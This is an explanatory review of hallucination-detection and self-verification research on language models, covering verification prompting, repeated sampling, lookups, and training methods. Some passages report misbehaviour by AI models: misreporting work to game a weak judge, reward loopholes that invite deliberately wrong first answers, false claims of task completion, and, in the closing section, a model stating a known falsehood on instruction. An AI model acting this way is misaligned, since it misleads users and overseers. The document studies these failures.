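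| Method | Right names per answer | Wrong names per answer | Precision | Precision, harder lists | Biography score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.59 | 2.95 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 55.9 |
| Joint | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.21 | – |
| Factored | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 63.7 |
| Factor+revise | – | – | – | – | 71.4 |

On the Wikidata lists, the two-step form cut the number of wrong names by 77% and the number of right names by 36%. Assuming revision only deleted names, the model accepted 64% of the right names and 23% of the wrong ones. That 41-point difference is about twice the imaginary checker's 20. Nearly two thirds of the remaining names were wrong because the drafts contained so many wrong ones.

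The biographies lost less. Factor+revise, the best form of the check, removed about half of the unsupported facts and kept nearly all of the supported ones. The average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying these counts by the scores shows that unsupported facts fell from about 7.3 to 3.5, and supported facts from roughly 9.3 to 8.8.

Revision also added some correct answers. On 418 questions that each had several short answers, Llama 65B's drafts contained 38% of the correct answers, and its factored revisions contained 46%.

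### Which parts of the procedure help

Hiding the draft helped on every task, which fits the finding that Gemma 3 changed its answers less often when it could see them. But the effect was modest. On biographies, moving from the joint form to the factored form, which hides the draft, added 2.9 points, while the separate comparison step added another 7.7. Without noticing the contradiction, a model can answer a verification question correctly and still leave the error in its draft.

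Asking about one fact at a time probably matters more. Only about 17% of the names in Llama's lists were right, but when the researchers asked a verification question about each name, Llama answered about 70% correctly. These figures measure different things, but the method works because the model is more accurate on the individual questions, and a correct birthplace exposes a name that doesn't belong on the list. Biographies usually start from a person and give the birthplace, so a model may answer "Where was Clinton born?" much more easily than "Who was born in New York?" GPT-4 also corrected some of its false claims about senators when asked about them in a new session.

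There is little evidence that each question needs its own prompt. The factored form, which uses a separate prompt for each question, did slightly worse than the two-step form on the Wikidata lists and slightly better on the harder lists.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also compared open questions with yes/no questions on the harder lists. In the factored form, precision was 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes/no questions, while in the joint form it was 0.15 with both. The factored answers contained only about 110 names, so the three-point difference is three or four names.

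Their examples from ChatGPT show the problem with yes/no questions more clearly than these numbers do. ChatGPT correctly answered 29 July 1957 when asked when the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida was born, but said yes when asked whether he was born on 27 July 1957. It also confirmed that John F. Kennedy Jr. was born in Boston, while saying in the same reply that he was born at a hospital in Washington.

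The study didn't test whether letting the model decline to answer helps. The best evidence that it does comes from the rewording experiment, where inviting models to say "I don't know" greatly reduced the confident errors that no rewording could fix.

In Chain-of-Verification's list tests, most of the wrong entries were real people or works that didn't fit the question. Clinton, for example, is a real person whose birthplace the model had stored. The Pellworth Institute is invented, so the model has no founding date to recall. An open question about the date also assumes that the institute exists, and this kind of wording misled GPT-OSS 20B in PhantomBench. If a model first dates the institute to 1931 and then to 1987, its revision may change only the year. Catching a nonexistent entity this way requires treating the disagreement between answers as a sign that the entity may not exist.

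### Comparing repeated answers

To detect invented book and article titles, Agrawal and colleagues asked a model three times, in separate sessions, who had written a work, and then had the same model estimate how far the lists of authors overlapped. They based the method on how detectives interview witnesses separately and ask them open questions. For "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", the model named Mark Braverman and three others in one session, and Ran Gelles and two others in another, with no name in common. If the model replied that it couldn't find the work, the overlap counted as zero, so declining to answer also counted as evidence that the title was invented.

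This is the most direct evidence here on nonexistent works, although the method worked only for the stronger models. A user who asked for the authors only once would have received a plausible list of names and might have taken it as confirmation that the work existed.

A little arithmetic shows why repetition helps. If a model gives its possible answers the probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, the chance that two separate replies agree is

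*q*₁² + *q*₂² + *q*₃² + …

Asking a question twice is more likely to expose an invented answer when the model's guesses vary. Suppose the model has no information about the Pellworth Institute and is equally likely to name any of 20 founding years. Two replies then agree 5% of the time. But if it gives 1931 a probability of 80%, they agree at least 64% of the time, although the date is just as false. Two guesses at a yes/no question agree at least half the time. Questions with many possible answers, such as a date or a list of authors, are therefore better tests than asking for the institute's country, since the model might guess the same country every time.

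*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) applied the idea to whole passages. GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style articles, mostly about people, and human annotators found something false in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. GPT-3 also wrote 20 more versions of each article, with some randomness. ChatGPT then read each version and judged whether it supported a given sentence of the original. The sentence's score is the share of versions that don't support it.

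Each score is precision averaged over all possible cut-offs. For finding false sentences, random guessing would score 73.0, GPT-3's probabilities for its own tokens scored 83.2, and comparing versions scored 93.4. For finding true sentences, the three figures were 27.0, 54.0 and 67.1. Four extra versions worked almost as well as 20 for ranking whole articles by accuracy.

### False answers that don't vary

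Comparing a model's answers to the same question doesn't catch an error that the model repeats every time. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model answers three times that 3,691 is not prime. Twice it gives 7 and 13 as divisors, and once 7 and 19. The model correctly answers yes to reworded versions of the question, such as "Is the number 3691 prime?"

The researchers tested rewording on the prime-number and senator questions from the snowballing experiment. This time they wrote the false answers themselves and measured how often gpt-3.5-turbo's new answers contradicted them. Asking the original question ten times exposed 48.2% of the false answers about primes and 29.6% of those about senators, while asking ten reworded versions once each exposed 93.2% and 97.0%. Repeating the original question worked no better with GPT-4, exposing 38.3% and 18.4%. Rewording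 raised these figures to 91.1% and 61.6%.

These gains probably exaggerate the benefit, because a model that called every number prime would have scored 100% on the first set. Zhang and colleagues also tested gpt-3.5-turbo's own answers to two sets of more varied factual questions. Rewording raised the AUC from 0.742 to 0.813 on one set and from 0.705 to 0.772 on the other.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common stable errors are. They took a model's most probable answer, sampled 15 more, and called an error *self-consistent* if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If this continues, repeated sampling will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

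Tan and colleagues also compared verdicts, measured by P(True), with repeated samples, measured by semantic entropy. The table shows the AUC averaged over four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

| Method | Trivia, varying errors | Trivia, stable errors | Science, varying errors | Science, stable errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, P(True) | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Comparing samples | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.46 |

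Comparing samples worked better on errors that varied, but was slightly worse than chance on stable ones. This is largely because the researchers defined stable errors as wrong answers that never vary. Right answers sometimes do vary, so the method rates stable errors as safer. Verdicts were only a little better than guessing on stable errors, with an AUC of 0.61. Asking for a verdict as well as comparing several answers should therefore catch some errors that either method alone would miss.

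A second model may help with stable errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave the same wrong answer to only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a stable error. This is more encouraging than the result for code, where models from different families tended to approve the same faulty programs. But the trivia and science questions had real answers, which Llama may have known. In the *SAC3* experiment, the second models declined to answer so many of the senator questions that, used alone, they caught fewer than half of the false answers.

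In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh and Shokri (2026) conclude that methods for detecting false answers detect consistency rather than correctness. They changed the prompts of existing tests and found more than 50% inconsistency on some, including the medical test Med-HALT.

### Newer models and rare facts

In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) repeated Chain-of-Verification with Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B. Their 528 prompts asked about real chemical compounds and crystals, many of them rare. The researchers counted errors only among replies that stated a value their software could read.

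The method barely helped. Errors in molecular formulas fell from 21.7% to 18.8%, while errors in a crystal's symmetry group rose from 5.8% to 6.0%. Errors in formation energy, the energy a compound gains or loses when it forms from its elements, fell from 31.3% to 29.5%, after correction for a minus sign that the researchers' software misread. A simpler prompt to criticise and revise the answer made formation energies worse, changing 55 right values to wrong ones and fixing 35 wrong ones.

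Rarity probably explains much of this. Before any checking, the models made no mistakes on the formulas of the best-known compounds but got 58% wrong for the most recent ones. The verification questions may also have been no easier than the originals. Llama 65B could check a list of New Yorkers by asking for each person's birthplace, but the obvious way to check a drug's formula is to ask for the formula again. Hiding the draft and asking an open question won't help if the model never learned the formula.

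The same study compared asking a model for a verdict with checking whether repeated samples agreed. A single advanced reasoning model, without tools, judged the formulas from all four models, so most of these checks were not self-checks. It caught 71% of the wrong formulas, and 86% of the formulas it rejected were wrong. A program that flagged a formula when eight samples disagreed caught 85%, but only 40% of the formulas it flagged were wrong. About 22% of all the formulas were wrong, so the judge rejected about 3% of the correct ones and the program flagged more than a third of them. Sampling suits someone who can look up every flagged detail, but the judge's objections are easier to trust without looking them up.

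Repeated samples usually disagreed on false formulas for rare compounds, contrary to what Polat and colleagues had expected. Comparing the samples caught 86% of the errors on the rarer compounds. Rare facts and consistent false answers are therefore partly separate problems. Repeated sampling can detect when a model lacks a fact, because its answers often vary, but it misses false answers that the model gives consistently.

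Scattered answers still don't reveal the right one. Polat and colleagues express the error rate after correction as

*e*₁ = *e*₀(1 − *dr*) + (1 − *e*₀)*φρ*.

Here *e*₀ is the error rate before the check, *d* is the share of errors that the check detects, and *r* is the share of detected errors that the model then corrects. *φ* is the share of correct values that the check wrongly flags, and *ρ* is the share of these flagged values that the model then makes wrong. This formula splits each rate in the earlier fix-and-break formula into a detection step and a rewriting step.

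When the check supplied the right formula from a database, it caught 82% of errors (*d* = 0.82), and the model corrected 97% of those (*r* = 0.97). With an initial error rate *e*₀ of 22% and very few right answers made wrong, these rates predict a final error rate of 4.5%, close to the measured 4%. Without a database value, *r* can be close to zero for a fact the model never learned. For formation energies, adding a check for disagreement between samples raised detection from 19% to about 95%, but the error rate didn't fall. The check also flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's right values, and only 46% of the values the models rewrote were right.

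A writer who deletes a doubtful detail doesn't need to correct it, so detection alone can be enough for fabricated citations. But deleting everything such a check flagged would have removed nearly all of Sonnet 5's formation energies, right or wrong. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) instead trains models to verify facts as part of their reasoning.

### Looking the detail up

The database check, which looked up a value only when something seemed wrong, cut formula errors from 22% to 4%. Most of the gain came from the models with the most errors. Error rates fell from 46% to 1% for Qwen3-235B and from 20% to 2% for DeepSeek v4 Pro. Sonnet 5's drop from 10% to 8% was not statistically significant, and GPT-5.5 had almost no errors to correct.

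In the 2023 studies, outside information gave a smaller advantage. Llama 65B with factor+revise scored 71.4 on biographies, compared with 61.6 for PerplexityAI, a chatbot with web search, although PerplexityAI's biographies contained more than three times as many facts. PerplexityAI still did better on very rare facts.

Manakul and colleagues replaced GPT-3's extra versions with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. This hardly changed how well the method found false sentences overall. But the score rose from 53.2 to 65.3 when they looked only for entirely invented sentences in articles that weren't invented throughout. When GPT-3 had made up nearly everything in an article, its own versions usually contradicted one another anyway.

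A failed search doesn't prove that a name was invented. Polat and colleagues built a program that looked up molecules and crystals by name in public databases. It found all 141 molecules, as expected, because the right answers came from the same database. It found only 27 of 127 crystals (21%), although all were real. It often couldn't turn a crystal's name into a chemical formula to search for.

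In the earlier example of 100 details, 60 are real and 40 are invented. If a search finds every real detail and no invented ones, every detail it misses is invented. If it finds only 21% of the real details and still no invented ones, it misses 47 real details along with the 40 inventions, so failing to find a detail raises the chance that it is invented only from 40% to 46%. Schwartz's failure to find *Varghese* was a strong warning because an appeals court's decision should be easy to find by its citation. Failing to find a pamphlet from a small harbour museum would be a much weaker warning.

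A search can also return the wrong record. When the program looked up rutile, one of several crystal forms of titanium dioxide, it searched by chemical formula and got the symmetry group of a different, more stable form. A model that used this result would replace a right answer with a wrong one and could cite a respected database for it.

Even with the right record, a checker can flag correct values as errors if it doesn't know how the recorded value was obtained. The researchers first compared the band gaps reported by the models with those in the database. A band gap is a property that determines how a material conducts electricity. The check flagged 116 values as errors, but 107 of those were correct experimental measurements. They didn't match because the database listed calculated values, which tend to be lower.

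A lookup can't correct a detail that the checker fails to extract. Claude Haiku 4.5 got half of its formulas wrong, and the database check left them unchanged because the model wrote the small numbers in a format that the software couldn't read. Ganesh and Shokri found that retrieved text can also make a model's answers less consistent.

A search for the exact title was almost enough to establish whether the computer science references existed, but it could not have shown whether a paper supported the claim it was cited for. To catch a false quotation like the one from *Tseng*, someone has to open the decision and look for the quoted words.

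## Can training make a model's self-checks more reliable?

Chain-of-Verification, repeated sampling and database lookups leave the model's parameters unchanged. Training changes them, so it could make the model's checks of its own answers more reliable without a special procedure each time a user asks for a check. How much training can help depends on what the parameters already contain.

Sometimes a model has stored a fact but fails to use it, as when GPT-4 named the wrong university for John P. Hale in one session and the right one in the next. Training can teach a model to use such a fact, but if the model never learned it, practice in checking won't supply it, and the developer would have to add text that contains it. For an invented court case, there is no fact to add, so training can at most teach the model to decline. That requires some sign in the model's hidden states that the name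 is unfamiliar, like the "unknown" feature in Gemma 2.

### Learning when to decline

The simplest way to teach a model to decline to answer is refusal training. Researchers ask the model thousands of questions, replace its wrong answers with "I don't know", and train it on the result. *Do I Really Know?* presents an alternative called VeriFY, which trains the model on written-out checks of its own answers. The table shows one of these training examples, called a trace, for the question "Who was US president when the first *Peanuts* cartoon came out?"

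| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| The model answers the question | Dwight D. Eisenhower |
| A larger model writes a verification question | Which US leader held office in the year the strip first appeared? |
| The model answers it without seeing its first answer | Harry S. Truman |
| The model answers the original question again, with the verification question and answer in its context | Truman |
| The larger model judges whether the first and second answers agree | They don't |
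| The model gives its answer or abstains | It says that it doesn't have sufficient knowledge |

VeriFY trains the model to abstain when its answer changes, even if the new answer is correct. In this trace, the model learns to withhold "Truman", the correct answer it had just given. After training, the model writes all the steps itself.

These traces contain false answers, which creates a problem. Training normally makes every token in an example more probable, so a trace that includes "Eisenhower" could teach the model to give that answer again. The researchers therefore *mask* the false answers. A masked answer stays in the context, where the model can learn to react to it, but it doesn't count towards the *loss*, the quantity that training reduces:

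loss = −Σ log *p*(token, given the question and everything before it),

where the sum covers only the steps without a false answer. In the *Peanuts* trace, this leaves out the first answer and keeps the rest. The researchers call this minimal masking. A stricter version leaves out everything up to and including the last false answer.

The researchers tested VeriFY on eight Gemma, Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, which they trained on trivia questions. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B on new trivia questions, as percentages of all questions. Self-consistency here means that the model answers several more times and declines to answer unless at least half of the new answers support its first one.

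| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined, though the original model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.0 | 22.0 | – |
| Refusal training | 64.3 | 6.9 | 13.4 |
| Self-consistency | 74.0 | 11.3 | 4.4 |
| VeriFY, no masking | 70.5 | 6.6 | 8.0 |
| VeriFY, minimal masking | 74.3 | 9.7 | 4.8 |

With minimal masking, VeriFY removed more than half of the wrong answers, but also 2.7 points of right ones. Refusal training removed more of the wrong answers, but also 12.7 points of right ones. If the VeriFY-trained model's first answers were as accurate as before training, it accepted about 44% of the wrong ones and rejected about 6% of the right ones. In the earlier example of 100 details, if a checker with these rates accepted a detail, the chance that the detail is real would rise from 60% to 76%.

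Self-consistency did almost as well as VeriFY for Gemma-2-9B, although it requires generating several answers per question. It did much worse for Qwen2.5-3B, whose share of right answers fell from 55.5% to 14.8%, compared with 50.0% under VeriFY. The small Qwen and Llama models often misjudged whether their own answers agreed, so a better judge might close much of this gap.

VeriFY reduced hallucination rates by 9.7% to 53.3% and recall by 0.4% to 5.7%, according to the paper's abstract. Recall is the share of questions a model can answer that it still answers. The detailed results for Gemma-2-9B, a 56% cut in wrong answers and a 6.1% loss of recall, are outside both ranges, so the two sets of figures must come from different calculations.

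All eight models gave more right answers with minimal masking than without it, but five also gave more wrong ones. Masking therefore seems to prevent needless abstention more than false answers, which is not the benefit its purpose suggests. Perhaps a model trained without masking practises writing false first answers, so it contradicts itself more often and abstains more often.

The training also reduced wrong answers on other kinds of question, but with a greater loss of right answers. On HotpotQA, minimal masking cut Gemma-2-9B's wrong answers from 46.7% to 23.7%, while its right answers fell from 37.0% to 30.2%.

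A model seems to need examples of gaps in its own knowledge to learn when to decline a question. Gemma-2-9B declined only 1.5% of the trivia questions after training on traces from Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 16% after training on its own traces with minimal masking. The researchers suggest that different model families represent uncertainty differently. A simpler explanation is that Qwen's traces reflect gaps in Qwen's knowledge, which aren't the same as Gemma's.

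VeriFY's main weakness for fabrications is that the researchers discarded every training trace in which the model repeated its wrong answer. The model therefore gets no practice with these stable errors, which repeated sampling also misses. If it dated the Pellworth Institute to 1931 both times, the trained check would probably accept the date. The researchers report no separate results for invented people, works or cases.

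### Learning to revise

VeriFY teaches a model when to withhold an answer. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried to teach Google's Gemini models to replace wrong answers with right ones. Tsui's 5,306 correction examples reduced Llama 3.1 8B's blind spot for planted mistakes, but Kumar and colleagues found that correction examples did little to help a model fix its own mistakes.

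The researchers tried two kinds of training example on mathematics problems. The first kind showed Gemini 1.5 Flash correcting its own wrong answer. The second paired one of the model's wrong answers with a right answer to the same problem. They also tried adding pairs in which both answers were right, to discourage needless changes. The table shows percentages of 500 test problems and includes SCoRe, the method they developed instead.

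| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Kumar and colleagues identify two reasons why the examples failed. The first is *distribution shift*. The examples contain mistakes the model made before training, but training changes which mistakes it makes. The model got better at correcting the old mistakes but worse at correcting its new ones. The second is *behaviour collapse*, in which the model learns to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged. In the fourth row of the table, an extreme case, revision never changed whether an answer was right.

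Reinforcement learning avoids the first problem because the model always trains on its current mistakes. The model writes its own answers during training, a program checks them against the answer key, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. But ordinary reinforcement learning still led to collapse, since a model can do equally well on the training problems by getting the first answer right and never correcting anything.

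SCoRe has two stages to prevent this. In the first, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the model's first answers close to those it gave before training. The model can then improve only by revising. In the second stage, both answers earn a reward if they are right, and the second also earns

bonus = *α* × (*r*₂ − *r*₁),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *α* is ideally above 1. Fixing a wrong answer adds *α*, spoiling a right one costs *α*, and any other outcome earns no bonus.

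A successful correction earns a total reward of 1 + *α* over both answers, while two correct answers earn 2. If *α* is above 1, a model could in principle earn more by getting the first answer wrong on purpose and then correcting it. The results show no sign of this, since SCoRe also raised the share of correct first answers from 52.6% to 60.0%.

Before SCoRe training, revision lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on the mathematics problems by 11.2 points. After training, revision raised accuracy by 4.4 points. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. Some of the original drop came from the prompt's wording, which included "there might be an error in the solution above". With prompts based on *Self-Refine*, revision lowered the model's accuracy by only one point before SCoRe training. So in mathematics, SCoRe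 mostly taught the model not to abandon right answers when the prompt suggested there might be an error.

In programming, training did more to improve the corrections themselves. After training, Gemini 1.0 Pro's accuracy on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, rose from 52.4% to 64.6% when it revised its answers. It fixed its program on 15.2% of the tasks, compared with 7.9% before training. Revising also helped more than generating the same total number of separate answers. With 32 solutions per mathematics problem, a vote among 32 separate answers improved accuracy by 7.4%, while using 16 answers and a revision of each improved it by 10.5%.

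Kumar and colleagues assume that models often have the knowledge they need but fail to use it. Their method, SCoRe, would do little to help a model correct a birth date it had never seen, because the model's guesses would almost never earn a reward, and a lucky guess would teach it only that date.

The reward also gives a model no reason to say "I don't know," which is the reply someone asking about an invented case needs. That reply doesn't match the answer key, so it scores zero, the same as a fabrication.

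### Rewarding an honest assessment

A developer can also reward a model for judging its answer correctly, even when the answer is bad. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this with mathematical proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. When they asked their proof-writing model to prove a theorem and assess the proof in the same reply, it tended to claim the proof was correct even when a separate verifier model easily found flaws.

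Shao and colleagues trained a model to verify proofs, using examples that mathematicians had scored as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The closer the verifier's score was to the mathematicians' score, the more reward it earned. It could therefore earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right low score, even if it made up the faults. To close this loophole, the researchers trained another model to check whether the faults were real and justified the score. With its help, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, as rated by that same model.

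They then trained the proof-writing model to write a proof and a self-assessment together. For replies in the correct format,

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment × quality of its reasons),

where the accuracy is 1 minus the difference between the model's own score and the verifier's. The table gives the reward in several cases, assuming that honest assessments come with good reasons.

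| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | At most 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a flaw always pays better than hiding it, and fixing the flaw pays better still.

To test the self-assessments, Shao and colleagues had the trained model write and revise 32 proofs for each of 31 problems proposed for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The proofs it scored highest were clearly better than its average proof. However, the verifier that judged these proofs had also supplied the reward in training, so the model may partly have learned what that verifier tends to score highly.

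The competition results are stronger evidence, because mathematicians marked the proofs. With a lot of computation, including 64 checks of each candidate proof, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. Shao and colleagues report that the proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and that for the other problems the model typically found the real faults in its own proofs.

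A verifier can find a gap in a proof without remembering anything about the theorem, but it can't check a citation to *Varghese* without information about which cases exist. A developer could give the verifier a legal database during training and reward the model for predicting the verifier's findings. The model might then learn which kinds of citation it tends to invent and become more cautious about them, but it would not learn which obscure decisions exist.

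### Confessions

A model might also misreport its work because a good-looking answer earns more reward than an honest one. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove that incentive by asking the model for a "confession" after its answer. The confession lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty. That score does not affect the answer's reward, so the model is not penalized for admitting a fault.

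In OpenAI's example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong, and it reported in its confession that it had not met the requirement. OpenAI deliberately trained a model against a weak judge that such labels could fool. The answers got worse at meeting the requirement while the judge rated them higher. The confessions, however, became more accurate, and by the end the model reported nearly all of its failures.

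*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that training models to confess works because an honest admission is easy to write and easy to check. A weak judge may miss a wrong word count, but it can confirm the error when a confession points it out.

OpenAI tested a version of GPT-5 Thinking on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour, including hallucination. On average, the probability that the model failed to follow its instructions and then didn't confess was 4.4%. OpenAI's wording implies that this is a share of all cases, not just of failures. At that rate, a model that failed in 20% of cases would not have confessed to 22% of its failures, and one that failed in 50% of cases would not have confessed to about 9%. The average also mixes hallucinations with other kinds of failure, so it isn't a false acceptance rate for fabricated facts.

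That rate is probably higher. OpenAI found that when a model missed a failure, it was almost always because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. A sincere false statement about *Varghese* is a mistake the model didn't realise it had made. The training wouldn't necessarily help, because the reward model doesn't receive the right answers. It scores how well the confession supports its claims, and without a legal database, it may be no better at spotting the invented case than the model that wrote it.

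Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. Training made models that had behaved badly more likely to admit it outright instead of only saying that they were unsure, but it made little difference when they had behaved well. The researchers warn that a model may confess honestly to what the developer asks about but leave out problems nobody thought to ask about. The model might flag a doubtful citation in its list of uncertainties, but only if it has some sign that the citation is doubtful.

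They also point out that, unlike a separate checker, a model writing a confession can draw on its hidden states from when it wrote the answer. They had not yet tested whether this makes confessions more accurate. Obeso's probes give some reason to doubt that it does, since they detected invented details almost as well when a different model had written the text.

### Developers' figures for 2026 models

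AI companies publish safety tests of new models in documents called system cards. The results are the developers' own claims, and they mostly concern how often models fabricate or misreport, not how often they accept a fabrication when asked to check it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company's reasoning models learn through training to "recognize their mistakes", but this is a general description of the training, not a measurement of how well the models recognise an invented fact.

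Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share the same parameters, describes an automated audit in which other models put Mythos 5.1 through about 4,100 test scenarios. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task, a measure that includes false claims to have verified something, like ChatGPT's in the Schwartz exchange. It was also less likely to misrepresent files, tool results or earlier messages. This second result is encouraging for checks against a document in the context, but it is weaker evidence about checks of facts recalled from memory.

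Anthropic tested recall of facts with AA-Omniscience, a set of questions on 41 topics that the model had to answer without a search tool. The score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, and declining to answer counts as zero. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, above every other Claude model except Mythos 5, which scored slightly higher but within the margin of error. Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

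So two models with nearly the same score can expose users to different numbers of fabrications. A score of 0.57 could come from a model that answers 57% of questions correctly and declines the rest, or from one that answers 78.5% correctly and 21.5% incorrectly. The first model would be much safer for someone who can't check the answers.

The same system card also shows that newer training doesn't improve every aspect of honesty. On a test called MASK, which pressures models to contradict their stated beliefs, Mythos 5.1 was less honest than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. When the developer's instructions called for it, the model wrote that the moon landing was faked, although it recognised in its reasoning that the claim was false. It complied partly because it judged the request to be low in harm.
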